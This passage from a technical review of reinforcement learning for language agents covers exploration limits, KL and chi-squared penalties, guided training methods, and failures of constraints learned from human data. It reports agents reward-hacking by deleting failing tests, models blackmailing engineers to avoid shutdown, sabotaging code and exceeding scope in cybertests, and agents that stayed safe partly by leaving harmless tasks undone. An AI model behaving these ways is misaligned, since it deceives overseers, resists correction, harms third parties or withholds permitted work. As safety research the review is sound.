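Further training on that question can't improve this figure, but it still concentrates the model on a few favored answers. In their experiment, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised success on the first attempt from 37.3 to 37.7 percent but lowered success within 256 attempts from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

Chen and colleagues then updated the model only on questions where all eight answers had failed. On difficult benchmarks, the updated model solved more questions within 256 attempts than the starting model did. They also found that after ordinary training, the model could solve some questions it previously couldn't but could no longer solve a larger number of others, so the total can fall even when the model learns to solve new questions.

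### Training that reaches further

In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) change how an agent searches by having it write a short strategy in words before choosing an action that follows it. The method samples the strategy at a high temperature and the action at a lower one, because random variation in actions is often superficial. During training, it also shows the agent earlier strategies for the same task and asks for a different one that avoids their flaws.

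In one phone task, the agent had to change a file's extension through a menu. In 16 ordinary samples, it tapped slightly different parts of the filename. With Strategy-Guided Exploration, it opened the menu in one of 16 samples.

On 606 hard coding problems, the starting model solved 69 percent at least once in 2,048 attempts, and doubling the number of attempts had stopped helping. The agent succeeded on 64 percent of single attempts after training with GRPO, and on 73 percent with Strategy-Guided Exploration. To average 73 percent, the agent must be able to solve at least 73 percent of the problems, including about 24 or more that the starting model did not solve in 2,048 attempts.

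The agent also exceeded the starting model's ceiling on a simulated household task. On phone and tool-calling tasks, it did so only when given several attempts per task. The method barely helped a model with 600 million parameters, which was too weak to use strategies.

These results don't show that the solutions were absent from the starting model, because Szot and colleagues measured its ceiling without strategy reflection or mixed temperatures. Choosing the two temperatures well was enough to raise the starting model's success within 16 attempts, so the solutions a model can reach depend partly on how engineers sample from it.

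In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model on an artificial grammar, where they could check every step it took. The grammar's rules replace strings with single symbols. They then rewarded the model for reducing long strings to a target symbol. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more than the 256 tokens allowed. The starting model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

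The trained model had learned to combine rules, although its original training data contained no combined steps. For example, one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", so the model went directly from "bae" to "a". Combined steps began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and became more common than single steps after about 12,500, so a short run would not have shown the change. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar gain when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits.

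### How much depends on the number of attempts

Wu and colleagues' dice puzzles show that the number of attempts can determine whether training seems to have given a model new abilities. After 1,024 attempts per puzzle, the starting model had solved 48 percent and ProRL had solved all of them, so researchers who stopped there would have counted more than half the puzzles as gains from training. After 8,192 attempts, the starting model had solved them all too.

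Smaller tests are even less conclusive. *KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent solved more tasks in two attempts than its starting model did in sixteen, and treats this as evidence of new ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 mathematics problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and found that the starting model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

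The grammar experiment recorded no successes, but rare ones are still possible. After 1,024 failures on each of 32 problems, the average success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 11,000, at 95 percent confidence. Abdulsalam and colleagues may have found a new procedure, but someone with enough computing power could still call its results "within the base model".

The number of attempts doesn't explain the whole disagreement, however. On boxnet, a planning task, ProRL still led by 49 to 35 percent after 16,384 attempts. Strategy-Guided Exploration and GRPO started from the same model, but only Strategy-Guided Exploration beat that model's ceiling. Longer training and better exploration evidently matter as well.

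### Rare harmful answers

Wu and colleagues counted correct answers lost during reinforcement learning, so their results don't show that it also removes rare harmful answers. A model can lose a correct answer in training because another correct answer earns the same reward. But if a harmful answer earns a reward that the model can't easily get otherwise, training reinforces that answer whenever it appears.

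Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how often a rare action has to appear during training for a model to learn it. Their small models played puzzles in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest. After two failures with the key, it was usually better to try another tool, but the researchers made that switch rare in the models' original training data. They then estimated how many groups of attempts would include at least one that switched and won. When about 10 such groups were expected over a whole run, the model learned to switch in one run in ten. This rose to half of runs with about 35 groups and nine in ten with about 80.

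When the switch appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. But with four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level did. A strong KL penalty raised the number of successful groups needed by only about half. Rarity and the penalty made the switch harder to learn, but neither made learning it impossible.

Nobody has tested whether the same threshold applies to the coding agent. If it does, the agent would easily learn to delete the test. About 6 percent of groups of 16 attempts would include a deletion, so the agent would have even odds of learning it after 560 groups. For an action with a probability of 1 in 10,000, reaching the same odds would take about 22,000 groups, or 350,000 attempts. A safety check with 8,192 samples would have a 44 percent chance of missing that action entirely.

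A model can also apply a learned action in new situations. In one of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' runs, the model never tried the alternative tool on one type of obstacle during training, but its probability of switching to that tool there still rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned the general habit from other obstacles. A coding agent might likewise use a rewarded shortcut in projects where it had never tried one.

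The ideal KL solution offers some protection when a good answer and a harmful one earn the same reward, because it preserves their original proportions. If 40 percent of the coding agent's attempts repair the program and 0.4 percent delete the test, only about 1 percent of the filtered model's answers are deletions. But the penalty helps least on hard tasks, where the agent most needs to improve. If only one attempt in 100,000 repairs the bug and 0.4 percent still delete the test, deletions make up 99.8 percent of the filtered model's answers.

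*DeepSeek-V3.2* filtered one set of synthetic agent tasks, keeping only those the model solved at least once in 100 attempts, so that training had something to reinforce. But if the checker accepts an attempt that deletes a test, that attempt also counts as a success. Cohen and colleagues also proved that even a strictly enforced KL limit can fail in situations the base model never encountered.

### Penalties that stay closer to the data

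*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes using the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than KL when a model makes rare answers common:

χ²(new ‖ old) = Σ new(a)² / old(a) − 1

Suppose a new model always gives an answer that the old one gave one time in a thousand. The KL divergence is 6.9 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 999. If the old model gave the answer one time in a million, KL doubles to 13.8 nats, while chi-squared rises to 999,999.

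The KL and chi-squared limits also differ in how much they let the probability of a rare action increase. Under the KL limit that matches a 0.1-quantilizer, an agent can take a one-in-a-million action about 20 percent of the time. The matching chi-squared limit of 9 allows it at most about 0.3 percent of the time.

With a chi-squared penalty, an answer's probability grows linearly with its reward instead of exponentially. If success earns a reward of 1 and β = 0.04, a very rare successful answer becomes at most 13.5 times as likely. The one-in-a-billion answer that the KL solution gave 98.6 percent of the time would still almost never appear. Resetting the reference after each round would undo this protection, because eight such increases are enough to make the answer certain.

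*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* uses the idea in χPO, a method that learns from a fixed set of human preferences. χPO provably reduces over-optimization, and its guarantee requires the data to cover only the good policy used for comparison, not every policy the model might try. Like other reliability limits, it does not protect against a harmful answer that is common in the data and scores well.

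The stricter penalty would suppress a one-in-100,000 honest repair as strongly as an equally rare harmful command. It would also make procedures like those in the grammar experiment much harder to learn.

Dymetman discusses a different remedy, which reverses the KL divergence to measure how well the new model covers the filtered model's correct answers. This preserves variety, but it is a poor way to keep a model from doing new things. As with the porter and the clone, the reversed divergence can be tiny even when the new model sometimes does something its reference never does.

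## Recorded trajectories in the training of language agents

Language agents are language models that act by using tools, such as a search engine or a mouse and keyboard. One task can take dozens of steps, and the base model often never succeeds, which leaves reinforcement learning with nothing to reinforce. A recording of a successful run shows a series of actions that earns the reward. Developers can train the agent to copy such recordings, but several newer methods use them only to help it find its first successes.

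### Long tasks with a single reward

On the OSWorld benchmark, an agent reads an instruction, such as to edit a file, looks at a screenshot, and clicks or types. After at most 15 steps in typical tests, a program checks the state of the computer and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, an agent gets each step right 80 percent of the time, and a single mistake makes the attempt fail. The agent then succeeds in 1.2 percent of attempts, and a group of eight attempts contains no success 91 percent of the time. Such a group provides no training signal for GRPO because every attempt gets the same score.

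Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance*, looked for the point where an agent's runs go wrong. They led an agent partway through a task and let it continue alone 32 times. On hard tasks, every continuation failed until the agent had been led past a particular stretch, after which some succeeded. They argue that extra attempts can't get an agent past such a barrier. This claim is too strong if success is rare rather than impossible, but extra attempts use a lot of resources when each one takes many tool calls.

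According to *Agentic-DPO* (2026), the recordings used to train agents commonly come from stronger models or scripted programs. Recordings of people are also plentiful, but *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026) notes that these mostly contain low-level actions and often lack the user's intentions or plan.

### LUFFY: adding a stronger model's answer

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, a method that trains a model on groups of eight answers to the same mathematics question. The model writes seven of them, and the eighth is a recorded answer from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Training makes each answer more or less likely according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average.

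If the model's seven answers are all wrong, the average is 1/8. The recorded answer gets a push of +7/8, and each wrong answer gets −1/8. If six of the seven are right, the average is 7/8, and the recorded answer gets only +1/8, the same as each of the model's own correct answers, so imitation weakens as the model improves.

Plain mixing had a drawback. The model mainly learned the recorded tokens it already found likely, and it soon stopped exploring. The push on a recorded token with probability p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is tiny for unlikely tokens. LUFFY multiplies it by

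0.1 / (p + 0.1)²

With this factor, a token with a probability of 1 percent gets about nine times the push that a 90 percent token gets, compared with about a ninth without it.

LUFFY averaged 50.1 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5 for ordinary reinforcement learning, 44.1 for copying the recorded answers, and 48.2 for copying followed by reinforcement learning. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, it scored about the same as ordinary reinforcement learning (57.8 against 57.3), while both methods that involved copying scored at least ten points lower. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, learned from hard problems when trained with LUFFY, but its reward fell to zero with ordinary reinforcement learning.

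*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) notes that researchers have studied methods like this mainly on single-answer problems. In *From Off-Policy to On-Policy*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried LUFFY on OSWorld, using recordings of 115 successful runs by Agent S2, a system that divides the work among a planner and other components. The table gives success rates in percent.

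| Training | Training tasks | Held-out tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55.1 | 5.7 | 22.9 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 58.0 | 5.3 | 23.6 |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 39.4 | 1.7 | 14.7 |
| LUFFY | 65.4 | 2.2 | 24.1 |
| BEPA | 73.2 | 10.3 | 32.1 |

LUFFY improved performance on the training tasks and reduced it on the others. Wang and colleagues blame the mismatch between Agent S2 and the learning agent. On a sample of tasks, the learning agent assigned a probability below 0.2 to 58 percent of the tokens in Agent S2's runs, compared with 27 percent of the tokens in its own runs.

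The BEPA method has the agent redo the recorded tasks itself. GPT-4o summarizes each recording as a plan, and the agent attempts the task with that plan in its prompt. The agent succeeded on 88 of the 115 tasks this way, and these successes were stored. If all eight of the agent's attempts at a task fail during training, a stored success replaces one of them. The agent's newer successes gradually replace the stored ones. The agent trained with BEPA solved about 25 of the 241 held-out tasks, compared with about 13 for reinforcement learning alone and about 5 for LUFFY. These rates are low partly because the held-out tasks include 211 that neither Agent S2 nor the starting agent had solved beforehand.

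*RePO* (2026) reports a related problem in LUFFY, where having to force the stronger model's tokens into the learner's vocabulary often makes training unstable on hard problems. Its remedy, similar to BEPA's, is to have the learner restate the solution in its own words.

### Guide: hints that disappear

With a hint, the learner writes the whole answer itself, so there is less mismatch to begin with. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (Nath, Lau and colleagues, 2025) starts from about 94,000 mathematics problems with human-written solutions. For each problem, GPT-4o writes a hint that suggests a direction without giving away the steps. The paper's method, Guide, shows the model the hint only if every unaided attempt fails, then lets it make the same number of attempts again.

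The model won't have hints when people use it, so training has to make the successful answers more likely without them. Guide weights each token by

probability without the hint / probability with the hint

A step that is 50 percent likely with the hint and 5 percent likely without it gets a weight of one tenth. If the model would almost never take the step unaided, the weight is close to zero. Nath and colleagues' analysis accordingly predicts that Guide helps only where the unaided model has some chance of success.

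The results below are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Solved on the first attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.4% | 58.1% |
| Copying the human solutions | 40.4% | 53.8% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 49.3% | 67.1% |
| Guide | 51.0% | 70.2% |
| Guide, with hints every time | 41.0% | 60.0% |

Copying the human solutions made the model slightly more accurate but reduced the range of problems it could solve with repeated attempts. Guide used the same solutions and improved both accuracy and range. It did modestly better than GRPO, but only when it withheld hints most of the time. When Guide gave hints every time, the model did much worse than with GRPO because it didn't learn to reason without them. A model with 32 billion parameters gained more from Guide, scoring 56.3 percent on the first attempt, compared with 52.9 percent with GRPO.

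### Starting partway through a successful run

Salimans and Chen taught an agent to play Montezuma's Revenge by starting it near the end of a recorded game and then moving the start backward. In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) do the same with language agents. Their method requires one successful run per task. The agent begins near the end of that run and, once it succeeds reliably from there, begins a few steps earlier.

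A second stage drops the recording, and the agent starts every task from the beginning. Training concentrates on the places the agent reaches by itself. This matters because the first stage narrows the agent's behavior. On WebShop, a simulated online store, eight short attempts from the same point ended in an average of 4.1 different places early in the first stage and 2.2 late in it. The average rose to 6.7 early in the second stage.

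Du and colleagues also split the credit for success between the opening moves and the continuation. The agent tries two continuations from each place that the short attempts reach. The opening moves get credit for reaching a place from which the agent tends to succeed, and each continuation gets credit for doing better than the other. A good opening can therefore earn credit even if one continuation fails.

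A small model trained only with the backward stage completed 68.8 percent of WebShop tasks. Adding the second stage raised this to 74.7 percent, and then splitting the credit raised it to 80.2 percent. In published results, GRPO reached 56.8 percent with the same model, but it had no successful runs to start from.

*AgentOmnia* (2026) uses a similar curriculum, in which the agent continues from the opening of a correct response, and the opening gets shorter as the agent's rewards improve. These methods need an environment that can be reset to an intermediate state. This is easy for a coding agent's files but impossible once an agent has emailed a customer.

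### ActGuide-RL: actions without the reasoning

Complete answers and hints require a person or a model to explain how to solve the task. Computers record clicks, commands and searches without that effort, and Ji and colleagues wanted to know whether these actions alone are enough to guide an agent. Their method, ActGuide-RL, adds a list of tool calls to the agent's prompt, such as what to search for and which page to open. The list is presented as a plan that may be incomplete, and the agent still does its own reasoning and chooses its own calls.

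In one comparison, an agent's success rate on single attempts depended on where the plan was placed. The agent succeeded 57.9 percent of the time without guidance and 85.7 percent with the plan in its prompt. When the researchers instead presented the actions as things the agent had already written or done, it succeeded 74.5 or 80.1 percent of the time, depending on the format.

The actions in the experiments came from a stronger model, Tongyi-DeepResearch, although the argument for the method relies on human action data being abundant. Ji and colleagues ran the model on their training questions, kept the runs that ended in a correct answer, and removed everything except the tool calls.

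The agent gets as little of this guidance as possible:

1. It makes eight attempts without guidance. If any of them succeeds, it gets none.
2. If all eight fail, a binary search finds the shortest opening part of the plan that leads to success. With an eight-step plan, it might try four steps, then two if four were enough, then three if two were not.
3. Training reweights the guided attempts as Guide does, to make the same behavior likely without the plan.

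Guidance on a task therefore stops once the agent can sometimes do it alone, and no test includes any.

Ji and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions that require searching the web, and tested on four benchmarks of the same kind: GAIA (103 questions), WebWalkerQA (680), XBench (100) and BrowseComp-ZH (289, in Chinese). The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. "Copying" means training on 4,000 complete runs by the stronger model, including its reasoning.

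| Training | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | XBench | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 3.8 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 25.2 | 12.1 | 18.0 | 15.3 |
| ActGuide-RL | 35.9 | 39.9 | 37.0 | 20.4 |
| Copying | 35.0 | 31.2 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Copying, then RL | 36.9 | 32.2 | 17.0 | 26.3 |
| Copying, then ActGuide-RL | 40.8 | 37.1 | 25.0 | 28.0 |

ActGuide-RL did much better than reinforcement learning alone. It clearly beat copying followed by reinforcement learning on two benchmarks, but lost to it on BrowseComp-ZH and was one question behind on GAIA. Copying also damaged other abilities. The model trained with copying scored 29.2 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while ActGuide-RL scored 36.9 percent.

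Three other base models gained 2 to 14 points over ordinary reinforcement learning. The largest gain is misleading because that model's GAIA score fell from 22.3 to 11.7 percent with ordinary training and rose to only 25.2 percent with ActGuide-RL.

Most of the benefit depends on withdrawing the guidance properly. On WebWalkerQA, the score fell from 39.9 percent to 35.0 without the search for the shortest plan, to 23.8 without the rule that reserves guidance for complete failures, and to 21.8 without the step that transfers guided successes to the unguided agent.

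Ji and colleagues expected human recordings to contain pointless actions, so they inserted irrelevant ones at random to simulate this. With 10 percent noise, the results changed little. With 20 percent, all four scores fell, and GAIA dropped from 35.9 to 29.1 percent, a loss of seven questions. This is a mild test because the agent doesn't have to follow the plan and can skip a stray search, whereas a person's mistakes tend to recur and may look like sensible steps.

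### Advice that gets worse

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) degrade their demonstrations more systematically. The demonstrator is a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which writes a short program of if-then rules for a task in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. The learner is a small neural network that estimates the future reward of each action, so the results apply only indirectly to language agents.

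One of their methods trains the network on successful runs of the program before it starts practicing. The network then tends to repeat the program's actions, including the bad ones. The second method, value warmstart, passes on which situations are promising but not what to do in them:

1. Train a temporary policy to copy the program.
2. Run this copy, including its failures, and record how much reward follows each observation o.
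3. Train an estimate V(o) of that reward.
4. Start the learner with Q(o, a) = V(o) for every action a, so that it prefers no action over another.

In both methods, the program also chooses some of the learner's exploratory actions. Its share is 25 percent of all actions at the start and falls to 2.5 percent over the first fifth of training.

In the main test, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door, put the key down and fetch a box. Kadkol and Wong took a program that did this perfectly and replaced one or two of its skills with random actions. An agent without advice received almost no reward in 2 million steps.

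Replacing the skill of picking up the key or opening the door with random actions barely hurt the program, which still earned a reward of about 0.88. With value warmstart, the learner approached 0.9 within about 500,000 steps. When the program moved randomly instead of walking to the door, its reward fell to about 0.56, but this delayed the learner only briefly. Moving randomly instead of finding the box cut the program's reward to about 0.2, and the learner needed nearly the whole run to catch up. When the program could neither walk to the door nor find the box, the learner's reward leveled off at around 0.6, with large differences between runs.

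The first method handled the same flaws badly. The learner began well by repeating the program's actions, but its performance fell to almost zero between 500,000 and 1 million steps. When one skill was missing, performance recovered to only 0.4 to 0.7 by the end.

Random actions are a mild flaw in a demonstration because they sometimes succeed by accident. Kadkol and Wong also wrote programs by hand, the worst of which could try the door before fetching the key. On the box task, the learner using the first method leveled off near 0.1 with this program but kept improving with two better ones. They did not try value warmstart with these programs, so we don't know how well it works when the advice is consistently wrong.

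### Help with search, but no lasting limit

Like Data-Guided Noise, these methods use trajectories to influence what the agent tries, and reward determines which behaviors it keeps. None of them uses trajectories to limit the final agent.

| Method | What the learner gets | Who produced the trajectories | When the help ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | A complete answer | A stronger model | It stays, but counts for less as the learner improves |
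| BEPA | Its own version of a recorded run | Another AI agent | When an unaided attempt succeeds |
| Guide | A hint | People, with GPT-4o writing the hints | When an unaided attempt succeeds |
| Du and colleagues | A start partway through | Any source, if the run succeeded | After the backward stage |
| ActGuide-RL | A list of actions | A stronger model | When an unaided attempt succeeds |
| Value warmstart | Initial value estimates and some actions | A program written by a language model | It falls to 2.5 percent of actions |

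Yan and colleagues removed the KL penalty. Ji and colleagues kept a very weak one (β = 0.001), but it pulls the agent toward an earlier model, not toward the recorded actions.

Developers can also put trajectories in an agent's prompt, either after training or instead of it. *Instruction Agent* (2025) gives an agent one expert demonstration of each task while it works. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) showed an agent the recorded solution to the most similar known task, which raised its success rate on everyday app tasks by 29 points. Such a demonstration keeps influencing the agent, but the agent can still ignore it.

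### Few tests with flawed human recordings

Very few experiments train language agents on flawed human trajectories and measure the effect of the flaws, and none of those described here does. Guide was based on correct human reference solutions, and the flaws in the other two studies that varied quality were artificial.

Real recordings have flaws. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, calls raw human demonstrations of computer use "often noisy and incomplete" and describes ways to clean them before training. *$R^3$* (2026), which trains robots to reason in words, includes an expert's recording in which the robot should move a blue cube but accidentally pushes a blue moon. The task succeeds anyway, so a filter that checks only the outcome would keep the recording with the mistake in it.

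The same filter would accept a recording in which a programmer makes a failing test pass by deleting it. LUFFY could make this worse, because its reweighting favors unlikely tokens. If the learner gives a token in the deletion command a probability of 0.5 percent, LUFFY strengthens the update toward that token about ninefold. Guide and ActGuide-RL would reinforce the deletion more slowly. If a plan raised the token's probability to 90 percent, they would give it a weight of only 1/180. But they use the recording exactly when the agent has found no honest solution, so the deletion might be the only success in the group.

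## Harmful and missing behavior in human data

A limit learned from people keeps an agent safe only if what people often do is acceptable and the records of their behavior cover the situations the agent will face. For language agents, those records are web text and logs of people's work. Neither condition holds reliably, and they fail in four main ways.

### Harmful text is common

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 3 million web pages, a million from each of three datasets used to train base models. The model separated toxic pages, which promote harm, from topical ones, which only discuss it. For example, a guide to committing financial fraud is toxic, while a policy debate about drug laws is topical. Toxic pages made up 4.1 percent of Common Crawl, 2.1 percent of C4 and 3.9 percent of FineWeb, although C4 and FineWeb already use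 keyword filters.

These figures are rough. In a test on 491 pages labeled by experts, 87 percent of the pages the model flagged as toxic were toxic, and it flagged 79 percent of all the toxic pages. Harmful pages were far more common in the test set than on the web, so false alarms may make up a larger share of the totals than they did in the test.

Harmful text can be rare overall and still be the most likely continuation of a particular passage. Mendu and colleagues cut 10,376 snippets of web text at points where a toxic continuation was especially likely, then had six base models continue them, always choosing the most probable token. When the opening was not toxic, the continuation was toxic 12 percent of the time. The figure was 76 percent for toxic openings, but in those cases the label covered the opening and continuation together, so the opening alone may explain part of the higher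 figure.

Because the models always took the most probable token, these continuations are typical of the models' behavior. A frequency cutoff would not exclude them, and a KL limit around the base model would let an agent produce them without penalty.

### The same act in another context

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SABER* that resetting a database is routine on a developer's test system but catastrophic on the live one. Suppose 95 percent of recorded sessions involve test systems, and programmers reset the database in 10 percent of those sessions and never on live systems. Resets then appear in 9.5 percent of all sessions, well above a 2 percent cutoff.

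A limit on actions can handle this in principle, because it applies to each state separately and humans never reset a live system. But the only visible difference between the two states may be one line in a configuration file. If the model that estimates human behavior assigns a 75 percent probability to the system being live, it still gives a reset a probability of 2.5 percent, which is above the cutoff.

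Hu and colleagues tested 13 models on 716 tasks in simulated software projects. Some tasks contained warnings that an agent could find only by reading the project's files. Even the best model committed harmful safety violations in more than 54 percent of runs. This rate also covers tasks with hidden malicious instructions and tasks where the agent had to choose between a safe and a risky method, so it does not measure sensitivity to context alone.

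Privacy depends on context in the same way. Philosophers and computer scientists use the term contextual integrity for the idea that information should flow only where the norms of its original setting allow. A shopping list may be fine to send to the family but not to a colleague who asked only for the office supplies on it. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 such scenarios and found that they disclosed something inappropriate 67.9 percent of the time on average. Nobody was trying to trick the agents, but a search procedure had selected scenarios in which other models leaked information, so the average is a poor guide to everyday use. The differences between agents are more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7 percent of scenarios and included the required information in 81.2 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in 98.3 percent and included it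 in 96.6 percent.

How often an agent does something can also depend on its peers. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents become more likely to disclose secrets when they see their peers do so. A limit that depended on how common a behavior was in such a group would loosen as the group's behavior got worse.

Sometimes the description of the context is false. Breaking into a computer is the goal of a security exercise but a crime outside one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Recordings of people doing such exercises would show them attacking whatever systems they could reach, so a limit based on those recordings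 would have permitted the models' attacks.

In a separate test of Claude Mythos 5, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations.

### Situations no person recorded

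Human employees don't learn from company email that engineers are about to switch them off and replace them with a newer version, but AI models have faced this situation in fictional tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which some models responded by blackmailing the engineers. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) adds cases of agents sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabeling data and coaching whistleblowers.

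Human records contain stories about the shutdown dilemma but no correct answer to it. According to the news report *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, Anthropic attributes the misbehavior mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". If that is right, the base model's probabilities in this situation come from novelists who were trying to write a good plot, and an agent that stayed close to the base model would stay close to the behavior of fictional villains.

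Cohen and colleagues analyzed unprecedented events, for which the imitator had no relevant data. A base model facing shutdown has plenty of data, but the data are misleading.

Anthropic proposes supplying the missing demonstrations by training on synthetic stories in which an AI acts ethically. But later training may not fully replace what a model learned first. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that language models tend to revert to behavior they learned from their original training text. The safety would also come from somebody's decision about what the AI in the stories should do, rather than from records of human behavior.

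### Ordinary steps that add up to harm

A colleague asks an agent to book a spa session for a client named Mei Lin. The session's page lists the hot tub at 40 °C. According to her client record, Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page is alarming on its own, and booking the session takes the same clicks as it would for any other client.

This is one of 600 scenarios in *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that use a computer through its screen. Each harmful task has a harmless twin that differs in one fact, such as a tub at 32 °C. Another version keeps the harmful task but adds a sentence stating the problem to the user's request. The table shows the range of results for the general-purpose models that the researchers group as open-weight or flagship, and for proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

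| Agents | Caused the harm | Caused it when the user stated the problem | Completed the harmless twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and flagship, without reasoning | 71–92% | 1–22% | 92–99.6% |
| Open-weight and flagship, with reasoning | 18–52% | 1–22% | 92–99.6% |
| Proprietary | at most 3.6% | not compared here | 24–84% |

(The ranges in the last two columns for open-weight and flagship models cover both settings together.)

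The proprietary models were much safer, but three of the five configurations were safer partly because they left work undone, completing 24 to 66 percent of the harmless tasks. Only GPT-6.1-sol at a low reasoning setting was both safe and useful, with a harm rate of 3.6 percent and 84 percent of harmless tasks completed.

The harm in the spa example comes from combined information rather than from repeated actions, as in the brake cable example. A limit on single actions would allow the booking, because people confirm bookings all day. A limit based on everything the agent has read could exclude it, since a careful person who had read both pages would not confirm it. Two annotators who looked at a sample of the harmful tasks said they would not carry out any of them as asked. But real records also come from busy receptionists who never compared the two pages, and the logs don't mark their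 bookings as mistakes.

The agents usually had the facts they needed. When the task required opening the decisive page, they opened it at least 99.3 percent of the time. Models also identified the danger when Zhou and colleagues asked them about the same pages. With reasoning turned on, some wrote down the conflict and still confirmed the booking. A separate check of whether the planned action is safe might therefore catch more of these cases than any measure of how often people take that action.

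### Penalizing what people rarely do

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made an early attempt to use human frequency as an ethical limit. They wanted a designer to be able to write a reward for shopping, say, without also listing everything a shopping robot must not do to bystanders. Their method adjusts the reward by comparing the agent with a policy estimated from human recordings:

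- If the agent takes an action more often than people do, and people almost never take it, the agent gets a penalty.
- If the agent takes an action less often than people do, and people nearly always take it, the agent gets a bonus.
- Otherwise, the reward stays the same.

The penalty and the bonus are both proportional to the KL divergence between the agent's policy and the human one in that state. Two thresholds define "almost never" and "nearly always". Between these thresholds, the agent is free to differ from people, much as it is above the cutoff in Only Support Constraint. Most limits have no such bonus, which can teach an agent to stop and help someone.

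The method assumes that most people behave ethically whatever they are trying to do, so Wu and Lin want recordings of people with many different goals, or none. If every recorded porter were on the way to the pharmacy, nobody would turn toward the laundry, and turning that way would look like a violation. If porters were heading everywhere, each harmless turn would appear in some of the recordings, and only the actions that people avoid regardless of their goal would stay rare. The method tolerates demonstrators with imperfect skills because the recordings don't have to show anyone doing the agent's task well.

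An action can be rare but harmless even when people have diverse goals. In the four-action trolley example, squeezing past was rare but safe. Assuming diverse goals also limits the method to rules that apply whatever a person is doing. For example, the method could learn from recordings of pedestrians that people don't walk into babies, but not that a pharmacy robot must keep certain medicines cold.

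The formula for the human policy causes a further problem. Wu and Lin borrowed it from research on human feedback, where each state has one correct action. In their setting it simplifies to

human(a) ∝ [C / (1 − C)]^n(a)

where n(a) is the number of times people took action a in that state, and C is the confidence placed in each recording. They set C to 0.95, so every additional recording multiplies an action's probability by 19. If the porter waits seven times in ten and squeezes past three times, the formula makes waiting 19⁴, or about 130,000, times as probable as squeezing past. Squeezing past then falls below any reasonable threshold and earns a penalty, along with the fire door. More recordings in the same proportions only widen the gap. A method that used the plain frequencies of 70 and 30 percent would not have this problem.

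For their experiments, Wu and Lin generated the "human" data with a program that moved at random while obeying ethical rules. In one task, a robot had to cross a room with 16 babies, five of them crying, to fetch milk as quickly as possible. With the adjusted reward, the robot ran into fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones, even more than the simulated people did. In a driving task, the agent hit far fewer injured cats, with no significant change in collisions.

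The agent can therefore learn a norm from data unrelated to its task. But the researchers put the norm into the data, so the experiments do not test whether the frequencies of behavior in real human data reflect it.

### Regions learned from labels

The alternative is to have people label examples as safe or unsafe, and to learn the boundary between them. Chen, As and Krause (2025) do this inside a language model in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*. They take the idea of a flat-sided region from convex constraint learning, but they learn their version, the safety polytope, from labeled text instead of safe demonstrations.

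At each layer, a language model turns its input into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. In two of the three models tested, the list has 4,096 numbers. The method passes the hidden state at the last word of a text through a small extra network, which produces features f that are mostly zero. Each feature is meant to respond to one recognizable idea.

**Half-spaces.** Each rule k has the form

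w_k · f ≤ c_k

A rule of this kind divides the feature space along a flat surface and allows only one side, called a half-space. A text counts as safe if it is on the allowed side of every rule's surface.

**Loss.** Training adjusts the weights w, the thresholds c and the extra network together, to make these quantities small:

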